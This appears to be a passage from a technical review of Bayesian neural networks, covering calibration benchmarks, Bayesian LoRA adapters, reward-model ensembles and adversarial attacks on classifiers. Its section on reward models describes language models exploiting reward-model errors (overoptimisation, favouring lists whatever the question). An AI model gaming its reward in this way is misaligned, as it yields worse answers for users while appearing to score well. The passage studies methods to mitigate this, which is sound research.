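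In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison. They corrupted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five strengths each. To compute one of their measures, the *expected calibration error*, they grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a network is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 70% of them, the gap is 20 percentage points.

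Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption increased. Good calibration on clean images didn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. Deep ensembles performed best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational inference did well on small images but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

Smaller studies also found modest gains. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compared ordinary image classifiers with Bayesian versions of the same networks. On familiar images from CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout reduced the calibration error of one architecture from 6.8% to 4.2% but slightly increased that of two others.

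*Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) compares how well Bayesian and ordinary neural networks detect unfamiliar images. In its example, an ordinary classifier recognises a photograph of a dog with almost full confidence up to a rotation of about 30 degrees, but predicts a cat at 40 degrees and a car at 80, both with very high confidence. The Bayesian methods sometimes detected unfamiliar images better than an ordinary network, but only marginally. All the methods did worse when the unfamiliar images overlapped even slightly with the training classes.

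### The *probly* benchmark

*probly* compared 23 methods in 2026 on two tasks. In *selective prediction*, the network answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. In detection, it has to distinguish unfamiliar images from images like those in training. All the ImageNet classifiers used the same 50-layer architecture, and the results are averages over three runs.

For selective prediction, the benchmark rejects a growing share of the images, starting with the most uncertain, and records the accuracy on the rest. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share rejected. A classifier with 80% accuracy would score 0.80 if it rejected images at random and 0.979 if it rejected all its errors first. More accurate classifiers also score higher, so the score doesn't measure the quality of the uncertainty alone.

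The detection score is again the probability of ranking a foreign image above a familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Near" images show objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but belong to none of them. "Far" images show textures, plants and animals.

| ImageNet | Selective prediction | Detection, near | Detection, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
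| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

(A credal wrapper describes the predictions of several networks by the lowest and highest probability for each class.)

The Bayesian network gained 0.003 over the single network in selective prediction and nothing in detection. On CIFAR-10, its detection scores were 0.828 for near images and 0.835 for far ones, well below the single network's 0.872 and 0.912. The deep ensemble scored higher than both, at 0.901 and 0.928, but ensemble-based methods took about 25 GPU hours to train on ImageNet, compared with 3 for a single network.

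The Bayesian network's poor result doesn't show that Bayesian inference performs poorly in general, because the benchmark's version uses variational inference with a narrow ImageNet prior, which limits how much predictions can differ between weight samples. But it is the kind of Bayesian network that most people have the resources to train.

The selective-prediction column doesn't directly test the output spread either, because the benchmark rejects images by total uncertainty, which includes data uncertainty. This is sensible, since an ambiguous image can cause an error even if all the weight samples agree.

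### Spread and mutual information with a thousand classes

*probly* normally uses mutual information for detection, but it also repeats the test with squared error as the loss, which makes model uncertainty the squared output spread summed over the classes. On CIFAR-10, switching to squared error changed the Bayesian network's scores by at most 0.021. On ImageNet, the deep ensemble's score for one set of near images fell more, from 0.849 with mutual information to 0.787 with the squared spread.

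One likely reason is the number of classes. Suppose half of the networks are certain of one class and the other half are certain of another. The squared spreads sum to 0.5, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose half divide their probability evenly over 100 classes, and the other half divide theirs evenly over 100 different classes. The two halves still disagree completely, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. But each of the 200 classes has a squared spread of only $0.005^2$, so the sum is 0.005, a hundred times smaller. Unfamiliar images may well produce vague predictions of this kind.

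Sale and colleagues' finding that the two measures detect unfamiliar images about equally well may therefore not extend to tasks with many classes. Checking only whether the networks choose the same top class works even less well. In the benchmark, the networks usually agreed, so this measure was zero for most images, familiar or not.

### A better posterior can predict worse

One might expect the errors of approximate inference to explain most of these disappointments. But in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues showed that networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can be less accurate than a single ordinary network when the inputs change. (*Covariate shift* is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.)

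They traced the problem to inputs that never vary in training. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is always 0. Multiplying 0 by a first-layer weight gives 0 whatever the weight is, so the training data contain no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. If a test image has noise in the corners, the network multiplies it by weights that are still random draws from the prior.

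Suppose 64 pixels are black in every training image, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and noise changes each pixel by about 0.5. Each hidden unit in the first layer then receives a random shift that later layers were not trained to ignore. Across weight samples, this shift has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.4$.

An ordinary network avoids this problem as a side effect of *weight decay*, which most training methods include. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight that the data don't pull elsewhere ends up near zero, and the noise then has almost no effect. Deep ensembles trained with weight decay benefit too.

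The same thing happens when inputs vary but always keep a fixed linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, then under the usual normal prior, the difference between their weights keeps its prior distribution after training. When noise makes the pixels unequal, the variation in that difference across weight samples contributes to the output spread.

In a linear regression model, the exact posterior would handle such noise well, because the weights that the training data don't determine average to zero. The predictive mean would stay the same and the spread would grow. In a deep network, the random shifts caused by these weights pass through nonlinear units, and averaging the outputs doesn't undo their effect. The spread may still grow and give a useful warning, but the prediction gets worse.

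Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made the networks more accurate under many corruptions. However, the weights in those directions are almost certainly close to zero, so noise there barely affects the predictions or their spread. If something important later appears in a corner of the image that hardly varied in training, the network will ignore it and the spread will not grow. The choice of prior can thus involve a trade-off between keeping predictions stable when inputs change and having a spread that grows in response to the change.

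### The prior over functions

Each setting of a network's weights defines a function, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that this prior over functions determines whether the spread rises away from the data. They began with infinitely wide networks, which allow exact inference for regression, so approximation error could not explain the results. For common architectures, the regions of high uncertainty did not match the regions without data.

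Bayes' rule only removes functions that fit the data badly, so the spread at a new input depends on how much the remaining functions differ there. That difference varies greatly across three simple priors.

- With the squared-exponential kernel from the previous section, outputs at distant inputs are almost independent. The spread rises away from the data until it reaches the prior's own standard deviation, $a$.
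- In the one-weight model $f(x; w) = wx$, every function passes through zero at $x = 0$. If all 100 training inputs equal 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the spread is 0.1 at the data, 0.01 at $x = 1$ and zero at $x = 0$. It is smallest where there are no data.
- Under a prior that allows only functions with a period of 1, training inputs between 0 and 1 determine the function everywhere. The spread at $x = 100.5$ equals the spread at $x = 0.5$.

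Each of the three posteriors is correct if its prior is. The third would predict well for a periodic signal, but very poorly outside the training range if the signal is periodic only within it.

These examples also show why one can't simply choose a prior that makes the spread rise quickly away from the training data. Under such a prior, the training data provide little information about any new input, so the network can't generalise far. A useful network has to treat a new photograph of a dog as similar to the old ones, even if the pixels are very different, without treating an unknown animal as familiar. A normal prior on each weight doesn't express that distinction.

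Some methods measure distance between a network's learned features instead of between pixels. SNGP, for example, limits how much each layer can distort distances and uses an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. In *probly*'s ImageNet test, SNGP had detection scores of 0.752 for near images and 0.767 for far ones, slightly below the single network's scores. The features are learned from the known classes, so they may omit what distinguishes an unknown object.

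### Why the spread can collapse in larger networks

Model uncertainty can also disappear because of how a model combines its parts. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with several ensembles, each of which averages $M$ networks, and measures how much the averages disagree. If the outputs of individual networks have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at some input, the averages have a standard deviation of

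$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $M = 12$, this is 0.087. As $M$ grows, the ensembles' averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between ensembles vanishes. The networks inside each ensemble still disagree as much as before, but a user who sees only the averages can't see this.

Kirsch trained ten ensembles on four points from a noisy sine curve and increased the number of networks in each from 1 to 64. The disagreement between the ensembles shrank even in the gaps between the points, where no data had been added. He then divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information between them fell on unfamiliar images of house numbers, and detection of these images became slightly worse. Part of the fall in mutual information may come from having fewer groups, since estimates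 from two predictions are biased downwards.

One large network may itself behave like an ensemble. Kirsch suggests that wide layers average over many units and so hide disagreement among the network's parts. He trained ensembles of ten networks of different widths on MNIST. Mutual information fell as the networks became wider, both on digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Christensen and colleagues saw a similar fall in larger networks, as an earlier section described.

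Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting subsets of its weights, favouring subsets that differed from one another but still fitted the training digits. Together, the ten had almost as much mutual information as a separately trained ensemble. This fits his hypothesis but, as he acknowledges, doesn't prove it, because the procedure searches for subsets that differ. The ten networks' predictive entropy was also worse than the original wide network's at detecting foreign images.

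Kirsch also draws, more tentatively, on the theory of infinitely wide networks, where he says all training runs reach the same function. That is true only if the networks' initial outputs are zero or negligible. With the usual random initialization, training removes the initial differences at the training inputs but leaves some elsewhere, so an ensemble of infinitely wide networks still has some spread, as does the exact posterior of an infinitely wide Bayesian network. Width alone therefore doesn't force the spread to zero, and the collapse in practice must depend on the architecture and training.

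A smaller spread doesn't always make detection worse. In the MNIST experiment, the gap between the average uncertainty for digits and for clothing narrowed in wider networks, but the detection score rose slightly. The score depends only on how inputs are ranked by uncertainty, and that ranking can stay the same even if every value shrinks. By contrast, Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found much worse detection for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10. In either case, a fixed threshold will miss more unfamiliar inputs as networks grow.

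### Bayesian adapters for language models

Nobody can keep a full posterior over the billions of weights in a large language model. Researchers therefore often restrict the uncertainty to a small add-on. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. A Bayesian adapter has a distribution over these added weights, or over which of them are active.

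*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applied the Laplace approximation to an adapter and tested it in a way that later papers copied. It fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then tested it under shift, first on similar school exam questions from ARC and then on harder specialist subjects such as law or engineering. The Bayesian adapter was much better calibrated than the alternatives under both kinds of shift, at about the same accuracy.

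In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared more methods on the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Their own adapter randomly switches off some of the eight columns of $B$ and the matching rows of $A$, with probabilities learned from the data. This adds only 520 parameters to an adapter of about 4.5 million. The table shows each method's calibration error, in percent, after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA.

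| Adapter | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | College chemistry | College physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 14.5 | 32.5 | 38.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.8 | 13.6 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 8.2 | 11.4 | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.9 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Variational inference (BLoB) | 3.4 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Learned random switching | 3.1 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 15.5 |
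| Sparse adapter without sampling (SoRA) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 13.9 | 16.2 |

The best Bayesian adapters cut the error by more than half under large shift. But their confidence was still off by 12 to 16 percentage points on college chemistry and physics, where every method answered only about 39% to 50% of the questions correctly.

The last row suggests that the spread doesn't account for all of the improvement. SoRA has one fixed set of weights, yet it did about as well as the Bayesian adapters on chemistry and only slightly worse on physics. Both SoRA and the adapter with random switching limit how much fine-tuning can change the model, which may help prevent overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the random switches with their average values and ran the model once. Calibration was still competitive, so part of the benefit came from the training method rather than from averaging over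 samples.

With ten samples, answering also took 5.5 to 10.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, depending on the method and dataset.

Calibration error evaluates the average prediction, so it doesn't directly test whether disagreement between weight samples signals an error. Zhang and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. They generated answers with several weight samples and used the degree of exact agreement as the confidence. A correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one with probability 0.82, both for their adapter and for BLoB, so agreement is informative but far from decisive. Exact matching counts two phrasings of the same answer as disagreement.

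Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) provide further evidence from regression in *BaLoRA*. They predict the band gap of porous crystals with an adapter whose randomness depends on the input. Its uncertainty estimates correlated more strongly with the actual error than those of an ensemble of LoRA models, and they improved with more sampling computation.

The gain was smaller for ordinary text prediction. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and separately examined the 5% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest uncertainty. On those tokens, the adapter reduced the calibration error from 1.60 to 1.26.

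### Uncertainty in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models contain *experts*, which are parallel blocks of weights. For each token, a small network called a router scores every expert and activates only the few with the highest scores. This design allows a limited Bayesian treatment in two more places.

*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied the Laplace approximation to the second layer of each expert. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on OpenBookQA and tested it on five other question sets. Calibration improved, and accuracy was higher than with the other methods on all five.

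Li and Wicker (*Variational Routing*, 2026) instead made the router probabilistic. One version drops random router weights, so the variance of the router's scores is a spread across weight samples. Another trains a small network to predict a distribution over the scores directly. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Granite model on OpenBookQA and measured how well each signal distinguished that dataset's questions from other questions.

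| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of expert choice, ordinary router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Variance of scores under dropout | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| Predicted variance of scores | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |

Both variances helped with the medicine and law questions but not with the easy school questions, which are the most similar to OpenBookQA. A low score on the school questions may be harmless, since the model may answer them well even though they come from another dataset.

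Comparing the variance with the entropy of the expert choice makes the variance look better than it is, because that entropy is a weak alternative. The Master's thesis that preceded this work, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, also reports the entropy of the model's final output. For the medical questions, this gave 0.762 with an ordinary router and 0.853 with the router that predicts a distribution. The router's internal variance gave 0.844, so the final entropy was at least as good a signal. The Bayesian treatment improved detection mostly through a better average prediction, which users could benefit from without using the variance.

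### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. As training continues, its answers become less like those that people rated, so the reward model's inputs become less familiar. Training also reinforces answers that the reward model overrates. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

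Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x) = \mu(x) - \lambda\, s(x)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward, $s$ the output spread across the reward models and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models rate one answer at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and another at 4.0, 4.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 0. The second has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. But its variance is 3.5 (dividing by the number of models), so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its penalised reward is only 0.75, and the first answer wins easily.

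Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as a cheap stand-in for human judgement of quality and trained smaller ones on its ratings, with 25% of the labels wrong in some experiments. They first tested *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. Using the ensemble cautiously almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved quality by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the ensemble reduced overoptimisation but didn't always prevent it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented overoptimisation without lowering quality.

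In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), Yang, Robeyns and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to a reward model's LoRA weights and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from its rewards. This also reduced overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and they had to train only one reward model.

A penalty on disagreement can't help when all the reward models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports such shared mistakes. For example, the reward models tended to favour answers formatted as lists, so the language model learned to write lists whether or not they suited the question. Ensembles did better than single reward models but did not eliminate the problem.

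Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This suggests a problem for Bayesian adapters, whose weight samples share one pretrained model and differ only in a few million added weights. Any mistake that comes from the billions of shared weights is likely to appear in every sample, which would keep the spread small.

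## Do random weights make a network harder to attack?

Random weights alone give a network little protection against a competent attacker. There are two theoretical arguments that averaging over weight samples should help, and early experiments seemed to confirm them. But when Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on Bayesian and ordinary networks in *Attacking Bayes*, both kinds lost nearly all their accuracy. Accuracy under attack here means the share of attacked inputs for which the predictive mean still gives the correct class the highest probability.

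### An ideal network without confident errors

Gal and Smith (2018) proved in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. Their proof is for two classes, and only confident predictions can count as adversarial examples. A prediction is confident if the probability of class 1 is above 0.9 or below 0.1, though other thresholds also work.

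One condition is that the network classifies every training input, and every transformed version with the same label, such as a shifted photograph, correctly and with complete certainty. For example, suppose the two classes are concentric spheres. If rotating an input never changes the network's output, one training point from each sphere is enough to classify both spheres perfectly. The other condition is that model uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is high everywhere except close to the training inputs and their transformed versions.

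The proof starts from the continuity of the output, which gives each training input a ball around it where the probability stays above 0.9 or below 0.1. No attacker can cause an error inside a ball. Outside the balls, the mutual information must exceed 0.469 bits, the entropy of a prediction of 0.9. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the network is not confident.

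This rules out confident errors but not uncertain ones. An attacker who moves an input out of its ball may lower the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.4. The network then predicts the wrong class, so accuracy falls unless the user discards uncertain predictions.

Gal and Smith stress that they don't prove such a network exists. Their condition on uncertainty is impossible to meet if read literally. At the edge of a ball, continuity keeps the probability at 0.9 or more, or at 0.1 or less, so the entropy there is at most 0.469 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. If the condition required *at least* 0.469 bits, a network could meet it at the edge only if every weight sample were completely certain there, with 90% choosing one class and 10% the other.

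Gal and Smith trained a Bayesian network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 5,000 artificial images they had generated of the digits 0, 1 and 4. A multi-step gradient attack with a radius of 0.1 succeeded on 14% of the images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on 52% and the noise on 3%. However, each step of the attack on the Bayesian network used the gradient from a single new weight sample, which gives a noisy direction.

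### Gradients that cancel on average

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, propose a different explanation, which concerns the attacker's gradient. Their version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) averages the gradient over $M$ weight samples:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_x L(x, w_m)\Big).$$

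If the gradients of different samples point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the attacker has nothing to follow.

The argument depends on the *data manifold*, the set of inputs that can occur. It usually has fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits never vary. With unlimited data, a very wide network learns the right output everywhere on the manifold, so an attacker can cause an error only by moving an input off the manifold.

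The data don't determine the network's output off the manifold. For every network whose output rises in some direction away from the manifold, another whose output falls at the same rate fits the data equally well. If the prior gives both networks the same probability, so does the posterior, and their slopes cancel in the average.

Carbone and colleagues state this result for the gradient of the loss, but the useful claim is about the gradient of the output, $\nabla_x f$. With squared error, the loss gradient is $2(f - y)\nabla_x f$, which is zero for any single network that fits exactly ($f = y$), even without averaging over weights.

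The proof also has a gap, because a mirror image for each network doesn't guarantee that the posterior gives both sides equal total weight. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier result as a conjecture and prove a version of it for infinitely wide networks, which are Gaussian processes. Their proof assumes that the manifold is a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin.

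For a kernel of the form $k(x, x') = g(x^\top x')$, the Gaussian process formula in an earlier section makes the predictive mean a weighted sum over the training inputs:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_i c_i\, g(x^\top x_i).$$

The weights $c_i$ depend on the labels but not on $x$. Let $v$ be a direction at right angles to the subspace, so that $v^\top x_i = 0$ for every training input. The slope of the predictive mean in that direction is then

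$$\sum_i c_i\, g'(x^\top x_i)\, v^\top x_i = 0.$$

With this kernel, moving $x$ any distance along $v$ leaves every $x^\top x_i$ unchanged, so the predictive mean stays the same. For the kernels of wide networks, which also depend on the length of $x$, the proof shows only that the slope is zero on the subspace itself.

Only the average slope vanishes. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the slopes of individual networks still vary, so an attacker may be able to fool each weight sample separately. In this theory, disagreement between the samples protects their average.

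A test of the prediction used data from a line in the plane and networks with one hidden layer. Widening the layer from 16 to 512 units reduced the average slope away from the line from 0.056 to 0.013 for networks sampled with HMC. The slope also fell for ordinary networks, from 0.434 to 0.123, so width helped even without a posterior.

The first results on images looked impressive. Carbone and colleagues attacked MNIST networks with 15 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at a radius of 0.1. Accuracy under attack was 97.0% for a network sampled with HMC and 93.8% for one trained with variational inference. In a later comparison at the same radius, Bortolussi and colleagues reported 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. They also found Bayesian networks harder to fool with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone.

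### Attacking one set of weights and predicting with another

A Bayesian network can draw new weight samples for every prediction, so an attacker prepares an altered input with one set of samples and the network classifies it with another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, study how much protection this mismatch gives.

Suppose the class scores are linear in the input. Let the *margin* be the correct class's score minus a rival's, and let $g$ be the gradient of the margin under the new samples. An attack $\delta$ then fails to make the rival win if and only if

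$$\lVert \delta \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\alpha < \text{margin},$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the attack and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, an attack in the best direction needs a length of 1. At an angle of 60 degrees it needs a length of 2, and at 90 degrees or more it never succeeds. The angle tends to be larger when the gradients vary more between weight samples and when their average is shorter.

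An attacker can reduce the angle by averaging over more samples. If a network has 500 inputs whose slopes vary independently between weight samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging the slopes over 100 samples leaves a random error of 0.01 in each average. The attacker then shifts every input by 0.1 in the direction that the averages indicate. The table shows the expected fall in the average log-odds of the correct class.

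| True average slope of each input | Same 100 samples at prediction | 100 new samples at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.02 up or down | 1.01 | 0.95 |

If the slopes cancel exactly, the attack has no effect on new samples. But an average slope of 0.02, a fifth of the variation between samples, is enough for the attack to work on them too. A fall of 0.95 changes the predicted class of an input whose correct class had a probability of 0.7.

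Däubener and Fischer correctly emphasise that the angle stays above zero even if the attacker takes unlimited samples, because the network's own samples still vary. But their derivation also shows that an attack's expected effect depends on the average gradient, not on the number of samples used for prediction. An attacker who knows the average gradient therefore does as much damage on average as if the weights were fixed and had that gradient. This matches their experiments, where using 100 weight samples per prediction instead of one raised a Bayesian network's accuracy under attack only from 35.8% to 36.5%.

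They also compared pairs of networks with the same architecture but different spreads. The table shows the average output spread for the correct class and the accuracy when the attack and the prediction each used 100 samples. The attacks had a Euclidean length of 1.5 on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Output spread | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
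|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, variational Bayesian network | 0.019 | 85.2% | 36.5% |
| FashionMNIST, infinite mixture | 0.047 | 85.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout rate 0.3 | 0.015 | 92.7% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout rate 0.6 | 0.020 | 93.7% | 47.0% |

In both pairs, the network with the larger spread resisted the attack better, the opposite of what one would expect if a small spread indicated robustness. In the FashionMNIST pair, the more robust network's gradients also varied about three times as much between weight samples, as the theory predicts.

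The FashionMNIST comparison is confounded because the two networks had different training objectives. The Bayesian network maximised the evidence lower bound, which penalises moving away from the prior, while the infinite mixture maximised the likelihood. The dropout networks are better matched, and the gap between them is smaller. Most of the attacks also took only a single step. Finally, the comparison is between networks, so it doesn't show that, within one network, the inputs with the largest spread are the hardest to attack.

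### How an attack can fail against a vulnerable network

A failed attack does not show that a network is robust, because the attacker may have had useless gradients. In this problem, called *gradient masking*, harmful inputs still exist near the original input, but the gradient is zero or points the wrong way.

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims of robustness and found errors that caused masking or otherwise weakened the attacks. One concerned the order of averaging. The code for the experiments of Carbone and colleagues averaged the gradients of the losses of individual weight samples, as in the formula above. But the network makes its decision from the average prediction, so the attacker should increase the loss of that average. Suppose the attacker can choose between two altered versions of an image in a two-class task with three weight samples:

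| Probabilities of the correct class | Average of the three losses | Average probability | Loss of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 2.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss across weight samples chooses the first version, which makes one sample's prediction badly wrong but leaves the network's decision correct. Maximising the loss of the averaged prediction instead leads to the second version, which makes the network's decision wrong.

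Very large logits caused another problem. If one class's logit is 110 higher than all the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the rest to 0. The computed gradient is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

The code also applied the *softmax* function twice. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically because it is built to take logits as input. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already passed through softmax. With ten classes, applying softmax again turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which makes the predictions more uniform and weakens the attack.

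Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, and tested the resulting images on the original networks. Accuracy on MNIST collapsed:

| Network | Published accuracy under PGD | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The corrections don't account for the whole difference, because the new test also used a much stronger attack, with 40 steps and a radius of 0.3 instead of the 15 steps and radius of 0.1 behind the published figures. Another test by the same researchers isolates the effect of the corrections. In 2021, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues had proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their attack used the gradient of a single random weight sample and a step size thousands of times larger than the radius. Correcting the attack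 while keeping the radius at 0.16 and the number of steps at 15 lowered accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2%.

In the original results, random noise did more damage than PGD. When Carbone and colleagues shifted each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the HMC network's accuracy fell to 85.0%, compared with 97.0% under PGD. They took the weakness of PGD as evidence that the gradients had vanished, as their theorem predicts. But a deliberate attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size, and when it does less, the attack needs checking.

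### Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with the standard attack radii of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and its posterior. PGD took 40 steps with ten weight samples at each, while the network averaged its predictions over 100 samples. The networks are small convolutional ones in the first two columns and 18-layer residual ones in the last. Each cell gives the percent accuracy under FGSM, then under PGD.

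| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 21.4 / 0.6 | 32.8 / 6.7 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 / 0.5 | 18.5 / 5.4 | 26.5 / 4.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 2.6 / 0.6 | 14.0 / 5.5 | 37.2 / 5.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 41.9 / 0.6 | 23.9 / 5.5 | 43.9 / 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 37.2 / 1.1 | 34.7 / 8.0 | 24.0 / 4.7 |

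(Function-space variational inference chooses the approximate posterior by comparing the functions that the weights produce instead of the weights themselves.)

Without an attack, all these networks were more than 92% accurate. Under PGD, they all fell below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the ordinary network did slightly better than the Bayesian ones.

The CIFAR-10 column shows why one-step attacks can mislead. The function-space method was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network under FGSM, but only half a point more accurate under PGD. Däubener and Fischer's comparisons rest mostly on one-step attacks, so the advantage of networks with a larger spread might shrink in the same way.

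A large radius can hide real differences between networks because it breaks every network without a special defence, so Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with smaller radii. Accuracy then depended strongly on the random seed and training settings, and the Bayesian networks showed no clear advantage. This conflicts with Bortolussi and colleagues' comparison, in which HMC performed far better at a radius of 0.1. The two groups used different networks, and Bortolussi and colleagues averaged the gradients of individual samples, which gives a weaker attack.

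The results for HMC are also less conclusive than for the other methods. Feng and colleagues could run it only on a network with about 100,000 weights, and each weight sample took 20 gradient steps. Izmailov and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 were thousands of times as long. The tasks differ too much to compare the runs directly, but such short runs may produce samples much closer together than samples from the exact posterior. How well a large network with an accurately sampled posterior would resist attacks is still unknown.

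The prior may matter as well. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts, who varied the prior of a three-layer network trained with variational inference. A narrow prior made the network more robust by limiting how fast its output could change, but it also prevented a good fit to the data. With a wide prior, the network fit the data better but was less robust. A narrow prior provides robustness by keeping the weights small, and an ordinary network can also have small weights.

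### Why the limit theorem doesn't protect finite networks

Feng and colleagues accept the vanishing-gradient theorem and dispute only the experiments. The theorem requires unlimited width, an exact posterior, and inputs on the data manifold. Real attacks violate at least the last condition almost immediately. PGD usually starts from a random point within the radius, which is off the manifold, where the average slope need not be zero.

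Suppose, for example, that the average log-odds of the correct class at a distance $t$ from the manifold are $3 - 400t^2$. At $t = 0$, the probability is 0.95 and the slope is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow. At $t = 0.01$, the slope is −8, and an attacker who follows it to $t = 0.1$ lowers the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27. The theorem allows such a curve for networks whose kernel depends on the length of the input, because it guarantees only that the slope is zero on the manifold.

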